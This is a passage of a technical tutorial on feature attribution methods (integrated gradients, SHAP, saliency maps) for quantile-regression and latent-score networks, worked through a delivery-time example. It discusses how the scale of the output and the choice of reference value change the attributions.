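# Feature attribution for neural networks that output a quantile or a latent score

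## What a quantile network outputs and what attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents its share in the model's output. If the input is a delivery order, the features might be its distance and the state of the traffic. The best-known methods are saliency maps, integrated gradients and SHAP. Researchers developed them mostly on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into named classes, to explain the probability of a class or the raw score behind it (the logit).

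Many deep networks output a quantile or a latent score. A quantile network predicts a threshold that the outcome will stay under with a chosen probability, such as the delivery time that only one order in ten will exceed. *Forecasting Value-at-Risk Using Deep Neural Network Quantile Regression* (Chronopoulos, Raftapostolos and Kapetanios, 2023) uses one to forecast the loss that a portfolio will exceed with some small probability, which is a quantile of its returns with the sign reversed. According to *Toto 2.0* (2026), quantile outputs are now standard among the leading general-purpose models for time-series forecasting. Other networks output a latent score, a continuous quantity that nobody measures and that the network infers from yes/no labels or from comparisons.

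Attribution software runs on all of these outputs without modification, but interpreting its results requires knowing exactly what the network estimates and what the method computes.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

Take a quantity Y that varies from case to case, such as delivery time, and a probability τ between 0 and 1, the quantile level. The τ-quantile of Y is the smallest value q for which P(Y ≤ q) is at least τ. At τ = 0.5 this is the median, at τ = 0.9 the 90th percentile. The marginal quantile describes Y over the whole population of deliveries. The conditional quantile describes Y only among cases with inputs x:

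Q_τ(x) = the smallest q for which P(Y ≤ q | x) ≥ τ

Quantile regression estimates this function of x, much as ordinary regression estimates the conditional mean. The difficulty is that nobody observes a quantile. Each delivery yields one time, and the distribution behind it stays hidden. Training therefore relies on a loss function whose average is smallest at the quantile, the pinball loss. For a prediction q and an outcome y it is

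L_τ(y, q) = τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.9, a prediction ten minutes too low has a loss of 9 and one ten minutes too high has a loss of 1, so the best prediction is higher than most outcomes.

To see why it sits exactly at the quantile, suppose five deliveries with identical inputs took 22, 25, 30, 38 and 60 minutes, and let τ be 0.7.

| Prediction q | Loss from longer deliveries | Loss from shorter deliveries | Total |
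|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7 × (5 + 13 + 35) = 37.1 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 38.0 |
| 30 | 0.7 × (8 + 30) = 26.6 | 0.3 × (8 + 5) = 3.9 | 30.5 |
| 38 | 0.7 × 22 = 15.4 | 0.3 × (16 + 13 + 8) = 11.1 | 26.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.3 × (38 + 35 + 30 + 22) = 37.5 | 37.5 |

The total is smallest at 38 minutes. Raising q by one minute lowers the total by 0.7 for each delivery above q and raises it by 0.3 for each delivery below q. When q is between 30 and 38 minutes, two deliveries lie above it and three below, so each extra minute changes the total by −1.4 + 0.9 = −0.5. When q is between 38 and 60 minutes, one lies above it and four below, so each extra minute adds 0.5. The total stops falling where the share of deliveries at or below q first reaches or exceeds 0.7, which defines the 0.7-quantile. Only the number of deliveries on each side of q matters, so if the slowest delivery had taken 600 minutes, the best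 prediction would still be 38, whereas the mean would jump from 35 to 143.

For a continuous outcome with cumulative distribution function F, the same balance holds where the derivative of the expected loss is zero. *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) gives this derivative as (1 − τ)·F(q) − τ·(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) − τ and is zero where F(q) = τ.

That result applies to one fixed x. For all inputs at once, Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, recall that the conditional quantile function, where it is unique, is the only function that minimises the expected loss, apart from differences on a set of inputs with probability zero. A trained network only comes near the minimum, and in general a nearly minimal loss guarantees closeness to the true quantile only in a very weak sense. For bounded outcomes and under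 mild conditions, Steinwart and Christmann prove that in the standard case the error is at most proportional to the square root of the excess loss. The constant of proportionality is larger where few outcomes fall near the quantile, as at an extreme quantile of a thin-tailed distribution. A network can therefore have an almost optimal loss at τ = 0.99 and still be some way from the true quantile. An attribution explains the function that the network has learned, including its errors.

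### One network, several quantile levels

Users often want more than one level, for instance the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles as the two ends of a 90% interval. The usual design is a shared network body that ends in one output, or head, per level. Tambwekar, Maiya and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Applications of Quantiles in Deep Binary Classification*, write it as Q_τ(x) = g_τ(g_c(x)), where g_c stands for the layers that all levels share and g_τ for a sub-network of the level's own. (Their outcome is a latent score behind yes/no labels, but the architecture is the same.)

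In *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026) show that an existing model needs only small changes to output quantiles. They started from a deep network that estimates tree height from a year of satellite images. They kept its original head for the median and added a small second head with ten outputs for other levels from 0.05 to 0.95. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the two heads, on the average of the eleven pinball losses. To test calibration, they counted how often a measured height was at or below the prediction. The share was 0.50 for the median head, over roughly 49,000 laser measurements, and 0.58 for the original model, which had been trained with a different loss.

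A plain average of the losses treats the quantile levels unevenly. For a normally distributed outcome, the smallest achievable expected loss is about 0.40 standard deviations at the median and about 0.18 at τ = 0.9. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) therefore recommends weighting each level by the inverse of its expected loss.

Two other designs are in use. DeepQuantreg, a model for survival times, fits a separate network for each level. This takes more computation and, as *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) points out, nothing keeps the predictions at different levels consistent with one another. *Aurora-X* (2026), a forecasting model, takes the level τ as an additional input. During training it draws levels at random between 0 and 1, and afterwards a user can ask for any level.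 Once the level is fixed, each of these networks is a function from inputs to one number, so the design matters fairly little for attribution. With a design like that of *Aurora-X*, however, the analyst has to hold τ constant throughout, because otherwise part of the explained difference comes from the change of level rather than from the real features.

Unless something prevents it, all of these designs can produce quantile crossing, in which the network predicts a lower value for a higher quantile level. Suppose the 0.8 head outputs 58 minutes for an order and the 0.9 head outputs 55. These outputs imply a 0.9 probability of arrival within 55 minutes but only a 0.8 probability within 58, so the probability of arrival between 55 and 58 minutes would be −0.1. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) calls crossing "a fundamental validity failure" for any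 use that needs a real distribution, such as prediction intervals.

The usual remedy is a penalty during training. Tambwekar and colleagues add to the loss, for every training case and every pair of neighbouring levels, the term

max(0, Q_lower(x) − Q_higher(x))

where the subscripts mark the lower and the higher of the two levels. The term is zero when the two predictions are in order and equals 3 in the example above. They multiply the sum of these terms by a weight, and found that a weight of 1 prevented crossing in most cases. Since the penalty acts only on training cases, it cannot guarantee order on new inputs. A network can guarantee it by construction, for example if it predicts the lowest quantile and then a series of nonnegative increments. *Toto 2.0* takes a simpler route and sorts its nine predictions before it returns them. *MACROCAST* (2026), a model for macroeconomic forecasts,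 also has nine levels and reports them raw, with the warning that they can cross.

The function being explained has to include the sorting step. In the example, the user sees 58 minutes as the 0.9-quantile after sorting, but that number came from the 0.8 head. An attribution computed on the raw 0.9 head would explain 55 minutes instead of the 58 the user sees.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

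Every attribution method discussed below takes a function f that outputs a single number, and an input x = (x_1, …, x_d). For a quantile network, f is one head, such as the one that estimates Q_0.9(x). Most methods also need a reference input x′, or a set of reference inputs, to compare with x.

The oldest method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to find which pixels of an image mattered for a class score. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is approximately linear near a given image, with the partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_i as the weights. The saliency map shows their absolute values, and one backward pass computes all of them. For a 0.9 head, the derivative with respect to distance is in minutes per kilometre. It measures how sensitive the quantile is to a small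 change in distance, not how many of the predicted minutes are due to distance.

Gradient times input, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, converts the rate into minutes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. The approximation is exact if f is linear, but it can fail badly otherwise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at the reference x′ = 0. The only feature must have caused this difference, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input is zero too.

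Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from reference to input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full difference. This is no accident. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of g is the sum over features of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i at that point. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1, and the left side becomes g(1) − g(0) while the right side becomes the sum of the attributions:

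IG_1(x) + … + IG_d(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The attributions add up to the output minus the reference output, a property called completeness. Raw gradients lack it, and gradient times input has it only for linear functions. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and comparing the total of the attributions with the difference in outputs shows whether that was enough points.

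Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for networks whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as a class probability, but completeness holds for any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, including a quantile head built from standard layers. They remark that completeness is most clearly desirable when people use the network's score as a number and not only to pick the top label. They mention a model that estimates insurance premiums, and the same reasoning applies to a predicted delivery time.

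### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In attribution the players are the features. The method needs a value function v(S), a rule that says what the output is taken to be when only the features in the subset S are known. Feature i then receives the average change that its arrival brings about:

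φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the number of features in total. The weight looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Put the features in a random order and reveal them one at a time. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are two orders, and the formula shrinks to

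φ_1 = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

Within any one order, the changes add up to v(all features) − v(∅), so their averages do too. For Shapley values, this form of completeness is called efficiency. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that these values are the only division that is efficient, linear in v, equal for interchangeable players and zero for players who never change v.

Shapley's theorem does not specify the value function v. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, and calls the resulting attributions SHAP values. When all features are known, v(S) is the prediction f(x). When none are known, it is the model's average output, called the base value. By the efficiency property, the base value plus the attributions equals the prediction. If f is a quantile head, every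 v(S) is an average of predicted quantiles, so we call this choice the average-of-quantiles value function. In the quantile-given-subset value function, v(S) is instead the τ-quantile of the outcome itself when only the features in S are known.

There are two ways to average over the unknown features. One is to average over the cases that share the known feature values. The other, which most software uses because it is far easier, is to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show how much the results can differ in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their model is f = y², which ignores its other input x, and they explain its output of 25 at x = 5, y = 5. That point is very rare in their data. Nearly all other cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, with an average output of 2.5. Under the first method, x = 5 implies y = 5, so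 x receives 11.25, half the difference between 25 and 2.5, whereas under independent draws it receives nothing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two averages agree in general only when the features are independent of each other.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on f = min(x_1, x_2), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line from reference to input, x_1 is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. Under the Shapley value, each feature receives ½ because neither raises the output while the other is still at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing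 that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so attributions are meaningful only together with their reference, path or value function. The example supports this view, since both results are computed correctly.

### Class scores and quantiles

In a two-class problem, a logit of zero (a probability of one half) separates "cat" from "not cat". A positive attribution can therefore be read as evidence for the cat and a negative one as evidence against it, and the decision boundary is a natural reference point. A quantile of delivery time has no class or decision boundary, and zero minutes is not a neutral value. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that anyone who wants an ordinary numerical prediction explained must specify a reference value, for example by asking why the model predicts an energy of 2,500 kilojoules per mole and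 not 1,000. The same holds for a quantile. An advantage over logits, which are abstract quantities, is that a delivery time can be divided into shares measured in minutes. This requires a method with completeness, so Letzgus and colleagues strongly prefer Shapley values and integrated gradients to plain gradients. They also warn that rescaling other attributions until they add up correctly is unlikely to show what each feature contributed.

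### The delivery example

A small artificial case makes it possible to check all of this by hand. Let delivery time Y, in minutes, depend on two features. Distance is 2 or 8 kilometres, and traffic is 0 (light) or 1 (heavy). The two are independent, and both values of each are equally likely. For given inputs, Y follows a normal distribution with

mean = 20 + 4 · distance

standard deviation = 2 + 6 · traffic

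To find the quantiles, let z_τ be the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for the median and about 1.2816 for τ = 0.9. A normal variable falls at or below its mean plus z_τ standard deviations with probability τ, so

Q_τ(distance, traffic) = 20 + 4 · distance + (2 + 6 · traffic) · z_τ

For a long trip in heavy traffic, the 0.9-quantile is 20 + 32 + 8 × 1.2816 = 62.25 minutes. One such delivery in ten takes longer. The complete set of conditional quantiles at three levels looks like this:

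| Distance | Traffic | Q_0.1 | Q_0.5 | Q_0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 25.44 | 28.00 | 30.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 17.75 | 28.00 | 38.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 49.44 | 52.00 | 54.56 |
| 8 | 1 | 41.75 | 52.00 | 62.25 |

Distance has a pure location effect, moving every quantile by the same 24 minutes. Traffic has a pure scale effect. It leaves the median unchanged and widens the spread, which raises the 0.9-quantile and lowers the 0.1-quantile. Heavy traffic would not realistically make the fastest deliveries faster, but the example assumes it does to keep the two kinds of effect separate. Because the formula multiplies traffic by z_τ, the effect of traffic depends on the quantile level and changes sign at the median.

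The marginal 0.9-quantile, for a dispatcher who knows neither distance nor traffic, is about 55.2 minutes. It is the solution of F(q) = 0.9, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the equal mixture of the four normal distributions, and it has no simple formula.

A network trained on enough such deliveries would approximate the four rows of the table. Using the exact formula instead of a network rules out estimation error as the reason if an attribution of the 62.25 minutes looks odd.

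## Choosing the scale: raw units, logarithms, probabilities or ranks

Engineers often train a network to predict the logarithm of delivery time, then convert its output back to minutes. A dispatcher's screen may then show the prediction as a rank among the day's orders. The choice of scale is largely a matter of convenience for prediction but matters a good deal for attribution, because how the output is divided among the features depends on whether the explained function f returns minutes, log-minutes or a rank.

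### Quantiles carry over to a new scale

If q is the τ-quantile of Y and h is a strictly increasing function, such as the natural logarithm, then h(q) is the τ-quantile of h(Y). This is because Y ≤ q exactly when h(Y) ≤ h(q), so the two events have the same probability. The five deliveries of 22, 25, 30, 38 and 60 minutes have a 0.7-quantile of 38 minutes, and the 0.7-quantile of their logarithms is log 38. Means do not generally have this property. The average time is 35 minutes, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 32.7 minutes.

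Modellers use this property to keep predictions within a sensible range. *On the Use of L-functionals in Regression Models* (2022) points out that a linear model of a quantile can predict impossible values, such as a negative delivery time. Modelling the log-quantile instead keeps the predicted quantile positive. For an outcome between two limits a and b, the transformation log((y − a)/(b − y)) keeps predictions between those limits.

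Hosseini (2010) proves in *Quantiles Equivariance* that the rule holds for any nondecreasing transformation that is continuous from the left, which covers logarithms and all other smooth cases. Textbooks often state the rule for every increasing transformation, which is slightly too strong, and Hosseini gives a counterexample with a jump. Let Y be uniform between 0 and 1, and add 5 to every value from ½ upwards. If the median is the smallest value that at least half the outcomes do not exceed, the median of the new variable is still ½, but transforming the old median gives 5.5. A decreasing transformation reverses the levels. For example, over a fixed distance, the 0.9-quantile of delivery time corresponds to the 0.1-quantile of average speed.

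### Attributions do not

Suppose a predicted quantile equals 1 at the reference, in whatever unit. One feature doubles it and another multiplies it by 5, so with both present it is 10. Code each feature as 0 at the reference and 1 at the input:

Q(x_1, x_2) = 2^(x_1) · 5^(x_2)

On the log scale the two effects add, 0.69 for the doubling and 1.61 for the factor of 5. Shapley values and integrated gradients both return these numbers, which are 30% and 70% of the total.

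On the natural scale there are 9 units to divide. The doubling adds 1 unit if it comes first (from 1 to 2) and 5 if it comes second (from 5 to 10), so its Shapley value is 3. The other feature adds 4 or 8, which averages to 6. For integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to x_1 is log 2 times Q, and Q equals 10^α along the straight line from the reference to the input. The integral of 10^α from 0 to 1 is 9/log 10, or about 3.91. Multiplying this by log 2 and log 5 gives attributions of 2.71 and 6.29.

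| Scale and method | Feature that doubles | Feature that multiplies by 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, either method | 0.69 (30%) | 1.61 (70%) | 2.30 |
| Natural, Shapley values | 3 (33%) | 6 (67%) | 9 |
| Natural, integrated gradients | 2.71 (30%) | 6.29 (70%) | 9 |

Integrated gradients keep the 30/70 split because of two facts that hold together here. The output depends on the features only through a weighted sum, s = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2, and the path is straight. At every point of the path the two partial derivatives then stand in the same ratio, w_1 to w_2, whatever increasing function turns s into the output. If that function is h, and s′ is the sum at the reference,

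IG_i = w_i · (x_i − x′_i) · [h(s) − h(s′)] / (s − s′)

A change of h alters only the last factor, which is common to all features. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property proportionality and list it among their axioms. In their example, the model is the cube of x_1 + x_2, the input is (5, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). Integrated gradients divide the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. Shapley values measured against a single reference guarantee instead that raising a feature cannot lower its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness results imply that no method that meets their other axioms can have both properties.

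Integrated gradients give the same percentage split on both scales only as long as the log output is a weighted sum of the features. Replacing x_2 by its square gives Q = 2^(x_1) · 5^(x_2²), which has the same outputs at the four combinations of 0 and 1 and therefore the same Shapley values, 3 and 6. On the log scale, integrated gradients still give 30% and 70%. On the natural scale they now give about 2.13 and 6.87, or 24% and 76%, because the squared feature has most of its effect late on the path, where the output is already high and a given percentage increase amounts to more units.

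The network could equally well take the square, u = x_2², as an input. It would compute the same quantile for every case, but its integrated gradients would return to 2.71 and 6.29. Integrated gradients thus depend on how the analyst codes the inputs, except for shifts and changes of unit such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that Shapley values stay the same when each continuous input is re-expressed one-to-one. Re-expressing the output does change them.

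The choice of scale affects plain saliency maps the least. By the chain rule, the gradient of h(f(x)) is h′(f(x)) times the gradient of f, and at a single point that factor is the same for every feature. A map for log-minutes therefore has different units from a map for minutes but ranks the features identically. Methods that combine several points can give different results on different scales, because the factor varies from point to point. For the logarithm it is 1/f, so changes in the output count for more where the output is low.

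The analyst has to know whether the conversion to minutes happens inside the network or after it. If separate code exponentiates the last layer's output, attributions computed on that output will be in log-minutes, even if the screen shows the prediction in minutes.

### Attributions in minutes

The argument for the natural scale is that attributions keep the output's units. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between values v(S) in minutes, and an integrated gradient multiplies kilometres by minutes per kilometre, so both are in minutes. If completeness holds, they also add up to a stated amount, and people can use them as quantities. Letzgus and colleagues mention setting prices and working out how much energy one part of a molecule contributes.

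Their auction example shows how a distorted scale can cause errors. A seller will accept no less than 1,000, and the higher of two bids is P = 1,100. The functions P, P²/1,000 and 1,000 + tanh(P − 1,000) all cross 1,000 at the same price, so all three correctly classify the bid as high enough. But the seller's gain, measured as the function's value minus 1,000, is 100 with the first function, 210 with the second and 1 with the third. Someone who only needs the classification might never notice the difference, but anyone using the second or third function to divide the gain among its causes would start from the wrong total.

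Attributions on the log scale have no unit, but they do have a practical reading. Taking the exponential of each one gives a factor, and the factors multiply to the ratio between the prediction and the reference prediction. This suits a statement such as "heavy traffic adds a quarter". It also makes predictions of very different size comparable, since an extra ten minutes matters more on a 20-minute trip than on a two-hour one. Changing minutes to hours divides every natural-scale attribution by 60 and leaves the log-scale ones untouched. (A latent score has no measurement unit to pass on in the first place.)

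Effects that add on one scale generally interact on another. In the delivery example, heavy traffic raises the 0.9-quantile by 7.69 minutes at either distance, which is a 25% increase on a short trip and a 14% increase on a long one. That model is simpler to describe in minutes, while the multiplicative model above is simpler to describe in logarithms.

### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Researchers have studied the effect of scale most closely on classifiers, where the same model's output can be expressed as log-odds, a probability or a yes/no decision. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a typical example from medical triage notes. Removing one of two redundant warning signs lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper concludes that probabilities artificially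 compress the attributions, and explains log-odds instead. Whether the compression is artificial depends on the purpose. If a nurse acts on the probability, 4.6 percentage points is the correct measure of what the sign adds when the other is already present.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived formulas for all three outputs, using a model with two independent, normally distributed features. The model adds the weighted features to an intercept and turns the sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. On the scale of the sum (the log-odds, if the curve is logistic), a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. On the probability scale, the value also depends on the other feature and on the variances.

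For a case that is exactly average in both features, both attributions are zero on the scale of the sum. On the probability scale, with an intercept of 1, coefficients of 1, standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the cumulative normal distribution as the curve, Kumar and Chandran's formula gives the features +13.5 and +4.8 percentage points. The predicted probability is 84%, but the average over all cases is only 66%, because the curve flattens towards 100% and cases above the mean gain less than cases below it lose. Learning that a feature is average rules out those low cases, which raises the expected probability, so the feature gets a positive attribution.

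Such conflicts are not rare. Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases with average log-odds of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 1 for the two contributions. The sign of the attribution differed between log-odds and probability in 6.5% of cases, and between log-odds and decision in 21.6%. The most important feature differed in 3.5% and 7.0% of cases, respectively. All four figures were higher when the average log-odds was 1. When the contributions were a hundred times smaller, log-odds and probabilities agreed almost perfectly, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range. Likewise, if quantile predictions span only a few per cent, minutes and log-minutes will give nearly the same shares.

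The order of the features can also change in summaries over many cases. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found different orders for log-odds and probabilities from one model, using probability attributions obtained by rescaling the log-odds ones. For one case and one reference, rescaling multiplies all attributions by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The factor varies between cases and references, however, so the order of the averages can change. Rescaling also only approximates the Shapley values on the new scale. In the multiplicative example, it would give 2.71 and 6.29 instead of 3 and 6.

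An analyst who computes SHAP values in log-odds still has to decide whether to average before or after taking the logarithm. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, consider a borrower whose log-odds of default, given the known features, are 0 or 4 with equal probability. Ordinary SHAP on a log-odds output averages these to get 2. Averaging the corresponding probabilities, 0.5 and 0.982, gives 0.741, whose log-odds are only 1.05. Sudjianto and Burakov show that 1.05 is the right value for measuring how much information the known features carry about default, provided that the model's probabilities are correct and the averaging respects the dependence between features. The value of 2 is for a different task, dividing a fitted score among the features.

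Quantile outputs raise the same issue under the average-of-quantiles value function. The four predicted 0.9-quantiles in the delivery example average 46.4 minutes, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 44.6. An order with a prediction of 45.5 minutes would be below the base value in minutes but above it in log-minutes, so the sum of its attributions would change sign. The quantile-given-subset value function avoids this because each v(S) is a quantile of the outcome, so its value in log-minutes is exactly the logarithm of its value in minutes. The Shapley values still depend on the scale because they are computed from differences between these values. If the 1, 2, 5 and 10 of the earlier example were such quantiles, the shares would again be 33/67 in raw units and 30/70 in logarithms.

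### Percentile ranks

Some systems report a prediction's rank among other predictions. If an order's predicted 0.9-quantile has a percentile rank of 90, then 90% of orders have a predicted 0.9-quantile at or below it. This share of orders is unrelated to the quantile level, which is a probability for a single order.

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, describe the practice in American consumer lending. A lender that wants to approve a fixed percentage of applications cares about an applicant's rank, and one that wants the best return cares about expected payoff, but the raw score is neither. Merrill and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells lending models, therefore pass the score through a smoothed version of its cumulative distribution and explain the resulting approximate rank. Without smoothing, the rank would change only where the score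 passes another applicant's, so its gradient would be zero almost everywhere and gradient methods would not work.

Let G be the smoothed cumulative distribution of predictions in the reference population and g its density. The rank of an input x is G(f(x)), and by the chain rule

∂G(f(x))/∂x_i = g(f(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂x_i

Converting a small change in the output to ranks multiplies it by the density g, just as converting it to logarithms multiplies it by 1/f. If 4% of orders fall in each minute around 40 minutes, a feature that adds two minutes moves an order up by 8 percentile points. Around 70 minutes, where each minute might hold 0.5% of orders, the same two minutes move it up by one point.

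Over a longer distance, this can change the shares considerably. Suppose 80% of predictions are spread evenly between 30 and 40 minutes and the other 20% evenly between 40 and 80. Compared with a reference order at 30 minutes, feature A adds 10 minutes and feature B adds 20, so the order's prediction is 60 minutes and its rank is 90. A alone would bring the reference order to rank 80, and B alone would bring it to rank 85. The Shapley values are 42.5 points for A and 47.5 for B. They are nearly equal, although B adds twice as many minutes, because whichever feature is added first is credited with the 80 points between 30 and 40 minutes. If the prediction is linear in the two features, integrated gradients give 30 points to A and 60 to B, by the proportionality explained above.

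In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) argue that methods which explain scores are inadequate for rankings, because a feature can change an item's score without changing its rank. In their example, a third-place college applicant's score rises from 4.4 to 4.6, which only ties her with the two applicants ahead of her. In a ranking of computer science departments, they found that interdisciplinary research contributed most to Texas A&M University's score, but systems research contributed most to its rank. Theory lowered the university's score but very slightly improved its rank.

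Rank attributions also depend on the rest of the population. If a holiday brings in many slow orders, an order's rank falls and its attributions change, even though its inputs and its predicted time in minutes stay the same. This suits someone who must decide which ten orders to send out first, but it misleads a customer who wants to know why her order will be late.

### Which question each scale answers

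In the delivery example, almost every question gives a different division between distance and traffic. The table compares a long trip in heavy traffic with a short trip in light traffic, using Shapley values throughout. An order's rank is the share of orders whose predicted 0.9-quantile is at or below its own, when all four combinations of distance and traffic are equally common.

| Question | Explained output | Distance | Traffic |
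|---|---|---|---|
| How many minutes does each feature add to the 0.9-quantile? | Minutes | 24.0 | 7.7 |
| By what factor does each feature raise it? | Logarithm of minutes | × 1.70 | × 1.20 |
| How far does each feature move the order up the list? | Percentile rank | 50 points | 25 points |
| How much does each feature add to the chance of exceeding 60 minutes? | Probability | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |

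Distance gets about three quarters of the total attribution in minutes, almost exactly the same share in logarithms, two thirds in ranks and half in the probability of missing a 60-minute promise. On the probability scale, distance and traffic share the 15.9 percentage points equally because a trip has a real chance of taking an hour only if it is both long and in heavy traffic.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that the user acts on, such as the decision if a bank uses its model to accept or reject applications, or the probability if it uses the model to estimate default rates. For a quantile network, this usually means minutes, because planners add delivery times and budget for them. Logarithms are better for comparing orders of very different length, and ranks are better for allocating a fixed number of places. The choice of scale also limits which results an analyst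 can compare. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes all methods explain the same output before comparing them, because otherwise a disagreement may come from the scale instead of the methods. For example, SHAP values in minutes and integrated gradients in log-minutes can differ even if both are computed exactly.

Of the four outputs, only the probability in the last row cannot be computed from a single 0.9 head. Two orders can have the same 0.9-quantile of 58 minutes but different probabilities of exceeding 60 minutes if one has a longer tail. To explain that probability, the analyst needs a network with enough quantile levels to reconstruct the distribution around 60 minutes, or one trained to predict the probability directly.

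## Choosing the reference value

All the attributions in the last table compare a long trip in heavy traffic with a short trip in light traffic. If the analyst had compared the same order with an average order, or with a promised time of 55 minutes, the same network and method would have given different numbers. Sarpong and Commey describe the reference as the answer to "Compared to what?", and for a quantile the user has to supply that answer.

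### Why a continuous output has no built-in comparison

For a classifier, the decision boundary already provides a point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise users of integrated gradients to choose a reference input that has a near-zero score and conveys a complete absence of signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. No delivery order is free of signal in this sense, since even a distance of zero kilometres indicates a very quick delivery.

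Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that even a linear model needs a reference. If f(x) is the sum of the terms w_i · x_i, feature i contributes w_i · (x_i − x′_i), where x′_i is its reference value. This equals w_i · x_i only when the reference contributes zero. In the delivery example, where each kilometre adds four minutes, a distance of 8 kilometres contributes 32 minutes compared with zero kilometres, 24 compared with the short trip of 2 kilometres and 12 compared with the average of 5 kilometres.

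Mamalakis and colleagues also tested a network trained to estimate the global mean temperature, with year-to-year natural variation removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. The network predicted 15.4°C for a simulated map of 2022, and they explained this prediction relative to four reference maps.

| Reference map | Predicted temperature | Difference to explain | Where the largest attributions lie |
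|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas help explain why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not why the Earth is warmer than 0°C. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for deep networks, gave almost identical maps when they used the same reference. In this case the reference mattered far more than the method, although Mamalakis and colleagues say the methods agreed because the network was simple and the task was nearly linear.

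Some methods use an implicit reference. Gradient times input compares the input with zero, and Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that the meaning of zero depends on preprocessing. If an engineer standardises the inputs by subtracting their means, zero stands for the average of every feature. In the delivery example, that is a 5-kilometre order in traffic of 0.5, which cannot occur. Higgs and colleagues recommend reporting the reference with every attribution.

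### Subtracting a reference value

Users can often name a reference output, such as a promised 55 minutes, more easily than a reference input. Letzgus and colleagues write this value as ỹ and define a new function to explain:

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

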